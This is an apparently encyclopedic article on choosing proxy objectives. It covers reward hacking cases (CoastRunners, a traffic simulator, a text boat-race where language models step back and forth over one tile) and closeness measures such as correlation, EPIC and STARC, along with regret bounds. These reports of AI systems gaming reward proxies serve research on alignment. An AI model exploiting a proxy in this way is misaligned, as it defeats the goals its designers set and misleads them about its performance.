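# Choosing proxy objectives: when resemblance to the target predicts better outcomes

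## Targets, proxies and the question of closeness

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can write down or measure directly. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and AI developers use automatic scores as a proxy for good behaviour. Optimising a proxy raises the proxy, but whether it also improves the goal depends on how the two are related and how strongly the proxy is optimised.

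OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited case in which a program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting objects along the course, not for progress around it. Assuming that the score would reflect racing, OpenAI's researchers included the game in an internal benchmark. The program found a lagoon where three of the objects kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, timing its turns to hit each object as it came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

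The assumption was reasonable, since a player who heads for the finish line will probably hit more objects by racing well. But OpenAI published no measurement of the link. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured such a link in *Correlated Proxies*, using a traffic simulator where a program steers a few driverless cars among many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy. The two are correlated under typical human driving. But when the program trained on average speed alone, its cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

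The *target* is what the designer wants, which many papers call the true or gold reward. The *proxy* is the number that the optimiser works on instead, and *closeness* is how well the two agree, which researchers measure in several ways. A *policy* is the rule that turns situations into actions or, in a language model, prompts into answers. The *reference policy* is the policy before optimisation. The designer conceived the proxy with this policy's behaviour in mind or fitted it to data from that behaviour. The reference policy was a standard model of human driving in the traffic simulator, and only the researchers' idea of how people play in the boat race. *Optimisation pressure* is how far training or selection on the proxy moves behaviour away from that of the reference policy.

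Designers almost always have to choose among proxies that can fail under enough optimisation pressure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the target. They proved that when the policy may be any rule that chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the target is unhackable only if the proxy or the target is constant. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain the persistent gap between proxy and target. It holds that a simple score cannot capture everything people value, and that strong optimisation exploits what the score leaves out.

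### How a proxy gets optimised

In reinforcement learning, the proxy is a number called the reward, which a program receives as it acts, adjusting its policy to increase the total. Ten years after CoastRunners, this procedure still fails on the boat race. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a small grid version of the race into text for language models. The model receives visible points for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score records progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible points. The visible score settled at about 22 and the hidden score near 0, against roughly 50 for completing laps, because the models stepped back and forth over a single tile. Both scores were near the floor before training, so training produced the gap. Unlike in the 2016 case, laps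 would have earned more visible points too. Training never found them, so the failure lay partly in the search and only partly in the proxy.

Open-ended answers come with no game score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies one: people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns from the comparisons to score new answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model on those scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In the form that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give, training maximises

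average proxy score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the trained policy, π₀ the reference policy and KL a measure of the distance between them. The ideal solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales, so a small β means strong pressure.

Best-of-n optimizes for a proxy without training the policy. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimization. The method is simple but competitive. In WebGPT, a project on answering questions using a web browser, OpenAI found that best-of-64 outperformed its reinforcement-learning model.

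Two measures of distance recur in the literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over the answers that the trained policy gives, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, less one:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]

KL and chi-squared divergence differ most on rare, extreme departures. Suppose one percent of a trained model's answers are of a kind it gives 22,000 times as often as it did before training. These answers add about 0.1 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) to the KL divergence and about 220 to the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues favour chi-squared because a model under a KL penalty can still drift into nonsense while the penalty stays small.

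For best-of-n, KL divergence and chi-squared both have simple upper bounds. The KL bound is log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers treated as the exact value until Beirami and colleagues showed that the true value can be lower. The bound is accurate when the reference policy rarely produces the same answer twice. With two equally likely answers, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, whatever the value of n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the chi-squared bound as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). At n = 4, the KL bound is 0.64 nats and the chi-squared bound is 1.3. At n = 1,000, they are 5.9 nats and 499.

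Neither number measures optimization pressure reliably in every setting. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the target score at every stage. As KL divergence grew, the target score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so they concluded that KL should not be used to compare methods. In tasks with many steps, small changes in action can also accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy in an insulin-dosing simulator that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare the situations that two policies reach as well as the actions the policies take.

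### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody relies on it to steer events. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means the proxy, the number people start to aim at. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, and that attempts to formalise it mathematically are recent.

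In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the law covers at least four distinct mechanisms. Three of the examples below come from *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short announcement of the paper.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the target plus random error, selecting for high proxy values favors large positive errors as well as high target values. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who may be a good deal shorter.

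*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the relationship between proxy and target was observed. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy without changing the target. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises students' marks without improving their learning.

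*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when a second party with its own goals exploits the choice of proxy. If scouts select players by height, for example, aspiring players will lie about theirs.

The boat race fits the extremal variant best, since circling in a lagoon is unlike anything people do in a race. One could also call it causal, because circling raises the score in a way that has nothing to do with racing.

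If well-behaved noise is the only problem, a designer can use the correlation between proxy and target on ordinary cases to estimate how much of an apparent gain is real, and a closer proxy is a better one. The correlation is a much weaker guide to extreme cases, and weaker still to how other people will respond once they know the rule. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower rise of the target score in their curves to noise, and its eventual fall mostly to extremal failures. They expected no adversarial effects from the models they used in 2022, but warned that more capable systems could break the pattern.

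### Three meanings of a better outcome

Whether a proxy gives good results depends on what they are compared with. The least demanding comparison is with the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to define *reward hacking*, which occurs when optimising a proxy that correlates with the target leaves the target lower than it would be under the reference policy. The designer would then have done better to keep the reference policy. The most demanding comparison is with the best achievable result. The shortfall is the *regret*, the target value lost by following the proxy instead of the target. When choosing a proxy, the comparison that matters is with the result a rival proxy would have given, which is a standard between these two.

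The same experiments show how much the verdicts can differ. The table gives target values from three simulators, where higher is better. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downside. In the insulin task, the proxy prioritizes the price of insulin over the patient's health.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the target |
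|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, all three proxies did great damage. With a penalty, all three improved on the reference policy, so whether a proxy passes this test can depend on the optimization pressure. The proxies still differed in regret. The traffic proxy recovered about 84 percent of the improvement that training on the target achieved, while the pandemic proxy recovered only about a fifth. The pandemic proxy therefore improved on the reference policy but fell far short of the best achievable result. These figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the best of several types and strengths of penalty, as judged by the target, which no designer can see outside a simulator.

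A proxy can beat a rival without improving on the reference policy or coming close to the best possible one. Suppose training on a second proxy for the insulin task, without a penalty, gave −300 thousand. That proxy would beat the existing one by a wide margin, but the patients would still be far worse off than under the reference policy. Low regret can also mislead if the reference policy is already good. A policy that falls from 98 to 96 on a scale of 100 is still near the best possible, even though optimisation has made it worse. Such cases may become more common as starting models improve. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model, which started from a higher target score, had less to gain from the same reward model.

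Pressure also limits how much a better proxy can show. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a proxy fitted to M comparisons and a policy that may move at most K nats from the reference. They assume that the target values of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the reference policy then cannot exceed

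σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. If K is small enough, a proxy fitted to 300,000 comparisons has the same ceiling as one fitted to 600, and the extra data can raise it only once K grows. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, the best gain did rise slowly with M, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. For the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve.

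Whether a proxy is close enough to its target can depend on how regret is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure regret in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a policy's answer beats one from the reference policy. A proxy that ranks typical pairs of answers almost as the target does can keep this regret low, given a suitable n, and still allow a large loss in average target value.

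In practice, a designer has two imperfect proxies, one of which matches the target more closely on the behaviour seen so far. Does the closer proxy give the better result?

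## Ways to measure how close a proxy is

Researchers measure closeness in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of proxies in opposite orders. Suppose a system can give five outputs, A to E:

| Output | Target | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Proxy P matches the target on four outputs but scores E, the worst output, highest. Proxy Q scores A, the best output, highest and gives the other four the same score. An optimiser that can reach every output picks E under P, which has a target value of 0, and A under Q, which has a target value of 1.

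Suppose also that the reference policy gives E 1 percent of the time and the other four equally often. P is the better proxy under light optimization pressure. With best-of-2, selecting by P gives an average target value of 0.78 and selecting by Q gives 0.71, because E rarely appears in two draws. Q overtakes P at n = 6. At n = 100, E appears in about 63 percent of the batches, and selecting by P gives an average of only 0.37, below the reference policy's 0.62.

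### Squared error and ranking accuracy

The simplest measure is the mean squared error, the average of (proxy − target)² over some set of cases. With equal weight on the five outputs, P's error is 0.24 and Q's is 0.99, about four times as large, but most of Q's error comes from its scale. Dividing Q by three doesn't change which outputs it selects, and it reduces Q's error to 0.19, below P's.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that the ordinary distance between two rewards, the square root of the summed squared differences, can be a misleading measure of how similarly they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. If a reward's values are tiny, it is very close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

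Ignoring units also has a drawback. In training with a KL penalty, tripling every score has the same effect as dividing β by three, so two proxies that differ only in scale produce different policies if the developer keeps β the same. A measure that ignores scale therefore works only if the developer sets the optimisation pressure separately.

Laidlaw and colleagues reject the alternative of requiring that proxy and target never differ by more than some constant, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

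Squared error is also out of reach for most reward models, since people who compare answers supply preferences and no target values. Ranking accuracy needs only the preferences. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define it over test examples that each contain one preferred answer y⁺ and K rejected answers y₁⁻ to y_K⁻:

accuracy = share of examples in which score(y⁺) > the highest of score(y₁⁻), …, score(y_K⁻)

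With K = 1, this measure is the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order. P gets six of the ten pairs right. Q gets four, because it ties the other six and the strict inequality counts a tie as a mistake. Half credit for ties would raise Q's score to seven. With K = 4, there is only one possible example, A against all the others, which P fails and Q passes. Which proxy scores higher therefore depends on how the test's makers group the answers and treat ties.

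Ranking accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whatever their size. Preferring E to A loses a full point of target value and preferring E to D loses 0.2, but each is one error. Shang and colleagues object to this equal treatment and to the assumption that every error does harm. They report that variants that weight mistakes by their likely harm usually predict training results better.

### Correlation on the reference policy's behaviour

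Laidlaw and colleagues measure closeness where the designer had some reason to trust the proxy, on the behaviour of the reference policy:

r = E_ref[ (proxy − its mean)/(its standard deviation) × (target − its mean)/(its standard deviation) ]

E_ref averages over the situations that the reference policy reaches and the actions it takes in them, and the means and standard deviations come from the same behaviour. Any reward with r above 0 qualifies as a correlated proxy. This condition excludes candidates such as the negative of the target, which would lower the target if optimised but isn't a reasonable proxy to begin with.

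Changing a proxy's units or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the correlation. Outputs that the reference policy rarely produces have almost no effect either. In the five-output example, P's correlation with the target is 0.94 and Q's is 0.71, so P looks clearly closer. If the reference policy never produced E, P's correlation would be exactly 1, whether P scored E at 1.1 or at a million. If all five outputs were equally common, P's correlation would be 0.21 and Q's 0.68. Q's correlation becomes the higher one once E makes up about 6 percent of outputs.

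Laidlaw and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because real proxies do go badly wrong in rare situations and a stricter definition would exclude them. The definition covers both hand-written and learned rewards. If a reward model generalises well to new answers from the policy that supplied its training data, it will correlate with the target on those answers. Their guarantee for correlated proxies therefore depends on how far the trained policy moves from the reference policy.

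Even on familiar behaviour, a proxy can correlate highly with the target without helping to choose between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by how easy the prompt is. Easy prompts tend to get better answers, so the scores correlate with the target across prompts. But all answers to the same prompt get the same score, so training on the model would not improve them.

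### Rewards that differ at every step and rank policies alike

In tasks with many steps, two rewards can disagree at every step and still rank all policies the same way. Designers often create such rewards on purpose. A program rewarded only at the end of a long task may never earn that reward by chance, so designers add smaller rewards for progress, which is called shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ, the *potential*, that gives each situation a number, and replace the reward R with

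R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here action a leads from situation s to situation s′, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting situation, and a discounted final potential that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal.

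A small example shows how this affects the measures above. A walker starts at position 0 of a corridor and has to reach the exit at position 3. The target reward gives 1 for reaching the exit and subtracts 0.1 per step. One designer adds 10 for each step forward and subtracts 10 for each step back, which is potential-based shaping with Φ equal to ten times the position and no discount. Another designer adds the 10 for steps forward but forgets to subtract it for steps back. The table compares a direct walk of three steps with a walk of seven steps that turns back twice. The last two columns compare each shaped reward with the target, step by step, over the longer walk.

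| Reward | Direct walk | Longer walk | Squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Bonus and deduction | 30.7 | 30.3 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Bonus only | 30.7 | 50.3 | 71 | 0.33 |

With the deduction, both totals rise by 30 and the direct walk still scores higher. Without it, the longer walk scores higher, and pacing up and down forever would score higher still. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs in shaping to additions that do not come from a potential. The language models that stepped back and forth over one tile in the grid boat race exploited points of this kind. The faulty reward, which lacks the deduction, is nevertheless closer to the target than the harmless one on both step-by-step measures.

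### EPIC

A distance between rewards should therefore ignore shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built one and named it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and moving to a random next situation, and M is the average of m(s) over all situations. If a designer raises the potential of s by 10, the reward for every step out of s falls by 10. The average m(s) also falls by 10, apart from a constant that the last term removes, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term γm(s′) likewise cancels any change to the potential of s′, the situation where the step ends.

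Next, the researcher draws steps from a *coverage distribution*, a chosen mix of situations and actions, and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The correctly shaped corridor reward lies at distance 0 from the target.

EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that don't show up in trained policies. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid, Path and Cliff, which favour the same route when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, Cliff favours a detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even though policies trained on them without slipping would behave the same.

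A small EPIC distance limits regret. If one policy is optimal for the target and another for the proxy, the second loses at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D/(1 − γ)

of target value, where ‖R‖ is the size of the target reward. K depends on coverage. It is large if either policy often takes steps that the coverage distribution rarely includes. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier on K‖R‖D is already 1,600, so the bound guarantees little unless D is very small.

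Gleave and colleagues tested how coverage matters in practice using a simulated maze in which a ball has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward functions by several methods and designed one, Mirage, to make the measure fail. Mirage equals the target except near a spot on the far side of the wall from the ball's start, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the target under three coverage distributions, then the target value reached by a policy trained on that reward. A policy trained on the target itself reached −5.19.

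| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, distance predicts the result under any coverage. Mirage trains the worst policy in the table, yet it looks closest when the steps come from random actions or from an expert, because neither often visits the bad spot. It is the maze's counterpart of proxy P. Mixing the two reveals the problem, because the expert gets around the wall and the random actions then stray from the goal into the bad spot. But a designer who doesn't know where the bad spot is can't be sure that a given mixture will reach it.

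*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the exact calculation needs every possible step, which is feasible only in small environments, so larger ones require sampling. EPIC also needs the target's values. Gleave and colleagues suggest putting in the effort once to get a good stand-in for the target, then comparing new proxies with it. If the stand-in lies within ε of the target, a new proxy's distance from the target is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

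### STARC and the angle between rewards

EPIC still treats some equivalent rewards as different. Suppose an action leads to a certain room one time in ten. A reward of 1 every time the action is taken has the same expected value as a reward of 10 only when it leads to that room, so swapping one for the other never changes how policies rank. The STARC paper uses an earlier proof that, within a given environment, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by shaping, a positive multiplier and this kind of redistribution among possible next situations. EPIC removes differences due to shaping and the multiplier, but not those due to redistribution.

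STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes all three. One version begins by replacing each reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where the average runs over the next situations that the action can lead to, and V is the expected total from a situation under some fixed policy, such as random actions. The result is the gain from taking action a once instead of following the fixed policy. It then divides the standardised reward by its overall size, which removes the multiplier, and measures the distance between the two results.

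STARC distances measure, up to constant factors, the angle between the proxy and target rewards after part of each is removed. A policy can be described by a list of numbers, one for each possible step, that record how often the policy takes that step, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers times the rewards. The lists for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in which value rises across the solid. Only the part of the reward that lies along the solid is kept, because the rest adds the same amount to every policy's value.

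Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for every STARC distance d in a given environment. If policy 2 scores at least as high as policy 1 under the proxy, switching from 1 to 2 reduces return under the target by at most U · d times the target's range, which is the gap in return between its best and worst policies. For some such pair, the loss is at least L · d times that range. U and L are positive constants that do not depend on the proxy or the target. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

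For a single choice such as the five outputs, standardising amounts to subtracting the average score. P is then 78 degrees from the target and Q is 47 degrees from it, so by angle, Q is the closer proxy. Q also gives the better result under strong optimisation. But the bound is for the worst pair of policies, and a smaller angle doesn't always mean a better choice. A third proxy that copies the target but scores C at 1.1 is only 33 degrees from the target, yet it picks C, which is worth 0.5, while Q picks the better output, A.

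On average, the angle tracks results. In a test on small random environments, each with 32 situations and four actions, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured the loss from optimising one instead of the other. EPIC's correlation with that loss was 0.778, and that of a STARC distance with the same measures of size was 0.856. With a different choice of measures, the correlation for an EPIC-style distance fell to 0.052. Sampling also adds error. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance to an equivalent reward was 0.90, when the true value was 0. The estimates still ranked the four rewards in the expected order, so they can be used to compare proxies, but their absolute size means little.

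Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for two further reasons. Its regret bound grows with the size of the target reward, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little. Also, two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment can still have a positive EPIC distance. However, Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to compare rewards without reference to any one environment. They note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in all environments, because every policy does equally well when chance alone decides what happens next. STARC gives tighter bounds on regret for an environment that the designer can sample, but EPIC is better when the policy may later face different conditions.

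### Unhackable proxies

If the STARC distance between a proxy and its target is zero, they rank every policy in the same order. Unhackability, as Skalse and colleagues defined it in their 2022 work on reward hacking, is almost the same condition. It requires that no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the target, but it doesn't measure how far a proxy falls short of this.

Q passes this test if the system must always give the same output. It scores some outputs equally when the target does not, but it never ranks two outputs in the opposite order. Q fails if the policy can choose at random. A policy that gives A half the time and E the other half scores 1.5 on Q and 0.5 on the target, while one that always gives B scores 0 on Q and 0.8 on the target. Switching from B to the mixture therefore raises Q but lowers the target.

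The theorem extends this to every task with finitely many situations and actions. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the proxy and the target each increase at a constant rate in one direction across the space of possible policies. If the directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. This is also true among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because small changes are still possible there. For example, a policy that gives A 99 percent of the time and otherwise E scores higher on Q than one that gives A 98.5 percent of the time and otherwise B, but the second policy scores 0.007 higher on the target.

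The requirement is therefore too strict to use for choosing a proxy. It rejects Q along with P, even though the policy that scores highest on Q is the best available and the one that scores highest on P is the worst. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies that score low on the proxy and high on the target, even if training would never produce them. They give the example of a program that learns to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest ignoring disagreements between proxy and target below some threshold, or weighting them by how likely they are to come up in training.

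With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A designer would have to know the target's values to check whether a proxy is unhackable. Laidlaw and colleagues call the general requirement clearly too restrictive, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes their correlation-based definition as less strict.

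### The cosine in the economics of incentives

Economists studying pay also use an angle to measure closeness. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that tying pay to something other than the employer's objective does not in general give the best incentives, even if the worker does not mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Distortion depends on the cosine of the angle between the measure's response to effort and the target's.

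Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a version with two tasks. A worker puts efforts a₁ and a₂ into them. The employer cares about y and can pay only for p:

y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + noise

p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

The worker receives a salary plus b times p, and the efforts cost the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂². The worker's best response is a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, so effort follows the measure and takes no account of f₁ and f₂. The bonus rate that maximises the total gain to both parties is

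b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²) = (|f|/|g|) · cos θ,

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths corrects for units. The cosine lowers the bonus as the measure points further away from what the employer wants, so a badly aligned measure calls for weaker incentives. In the terms used for AI systems, it calls for less optimisation pressure.

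Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that if the worker does not mind risk, the square of the cosine is the share of the best possible gain that a contract based on the measure can achieve. Suppose the employer values two tasks equally and the measure registers only the first. The angle is then 45 degrees, so the best contract based on that measure achieves half of the possible gain.

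The cosine differs from the correlation between p and y. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the confusion between the two, and gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect the long run. The reward model that scores only the ease of the prompt is a more extreme case, because its correlation with the target comes entirely from things the policy cannot change.

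Baker's cosine assumes that tasks are equally hard and that effort on one does not change how hard the other is. Budde gives an example in which effort on one task makes the other easier. The employer values only the first task, but the measure rewards both equally. The squared cosine predicts that this measure will achieve half of the best possible gain. The true share is three quarters, because even the ideal worker would put some effort into the second task. The example also includes a perfectly aligned measure with the same signal-to-noise ratio by the usual formula. If the worker dislikes risk strongly enough, the employer still does better with the first, distorted measure, because it draws out more effort for the risk it imposes, and this outweighs the loss from misdirected effort.

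## When a closer proxy guarantees a better result

Proxy Q gets most of its scores wrong and still picks the best output, so a useful guarantee has to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, do this for any choice in which somebody picks the option with the highest proxy score:

regret ≤ min over x of {[best target value − target(x)] + [target(x) − proxy(x)]} + max over x of [proxy(x) − target(x)]

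The minimum is small if at least one option is nearly the best and the proxy does not undervalue it by much. The maximum is the proxy's largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if the proxy overrates no option by much.

The two brackets inside the minimum add up to the best target value minus the proxy score of x, so the minimum is the best target value minus the highest proxy score. For P this is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. P's largest overestimate is 1.1, on E, so the bound is 1.0, which equals the target value lost by choosing E. Dividing Q by three gives A a score of 1 and every other option a score of 0. This scaled proxy undervalues B by 0.8 and C by 0.5, but it overrates nothing, and its bound is 0. One large overestimate is enough to ruin the choice, whereas underestimates do harm only when they affect every good option at once.

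Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than e in either direction. Take x to be the best option. The first bracket is 0, the second is at most e, and the largest overestimate is at most e, so the regret is at most 2e. The regret can reach 2e. For example, if two options are worth 1 and 0.8 and the proxy scores both at 0.9, its error is 0.1 on each, and choosing the worse option gives a regret of 0.2. In the five-output example, A is worth 0.2 more than B, so any proxy with errors below 0.1 everywhere will rank A first.

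A smaller e lowers the upper bound on the loss, but the loss itself may not fall. For example, a proxy that matches the target except for scoring B at 1.1 is wrong by at most 0.3, while the rescaled Q is wrong by up to 0.8. Yet choosing by the more accurate proxy gives B and a loss of 0.2, while choosing by Q gives no loss. The bound guarantees a better result from the closer proxy only if it limits that proxy's loss to less than the other proxy's actual loss.

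Buckman and colleagues use the bound to study a designer who must choose a policy using a fixed set of records and no new trials. The proxy is each policy's value as estimated from those records. They argue that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and that the records hold little information about most of them. A search through all policies will probably find one whose value is overestimated, and that policy will probably be bad.

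Their remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. If u(x) is the uncertainty about policy x and α is the fraction of it that the designer subtracts, then with high probability

regret ≤ min over x of {[best target value − target(x)] + (1 + α) · u(x)} + (1 − α) · max over x of u(x).

Suppose the records give the value of the best policy to within 0.05, but that of the least familiar policy only to within 0.6. Without pessimism, the bound is 0.65. With α = 1, the least familiar policy no longer affects the bound, which falls to 0.10. The designer then needs good information about only one good policy.

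According to Buckman and colleagues, no good estimate of u existed for neural networks in 2020. The practical substitute was to penalise any departure from the policy that had produced the records, which in effect treats everything unfamiliar as equally uncertain. In their tests on a small grid, this substitute did somewhat better than copying the recorded behaviour but did not approach the best policy, however much data they added. In Freeway, a simplified Atari game, the pessimistic method barely beat plain copying, while the method without pessimism came close to the best result on moderately varied data.

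### Correlation and the penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

More records eventually correct an estimate that is wrong for lack of data, but they do not fix a proxy such as average speed, which rewards the wrong thing. A designer may know such a proxy's correlation r with the target on the reference policy's behaviour but, as P showed, r alone puts no limit on overestimates elsewhere.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combine r with a limit on how far the new policy moves. They compare policies by their *occupancy*, the same record of how often a policy takes each step that STARC uses. Let g be the gain in the proxy over the reference policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies. With every gain in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, they prove that

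target gain ≥ (1/r) · [g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²].

The proof splits the proxy into r times the target and a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with the target on familiar behaviour and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). When a policy changes, the average of any quantity can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder can account for at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² of the proxy's gain. Any gain beyond that must have come from the target.

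The penalty is needed because training on the proxy alone can raise g through either the target or the remainder, and the remainder is usually easier to raise far from the reference policy. Subtracting λ · √χ² from the proxy score, with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, removes the most that the remainder could have contributed. As the correlation rises, less of the proxy is remainder, so λ falls, though slowly. It is 0.87 standard deviations at r = 0.5, 0.44 at r = 0.9 and still 0.14 at r = 0.99.

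For a given distance from the reference policy, a closer proxy can support a larger guarantee. Because g cannot exceed √χ², the theorem can guarantee at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², which is 0.27√χ² at r = 0.5 and 0.63√χ² at r = 0.9. This maximum rises with r even though the factor 1/r alone makes a positive bracket larger for poorly correlated proxies.

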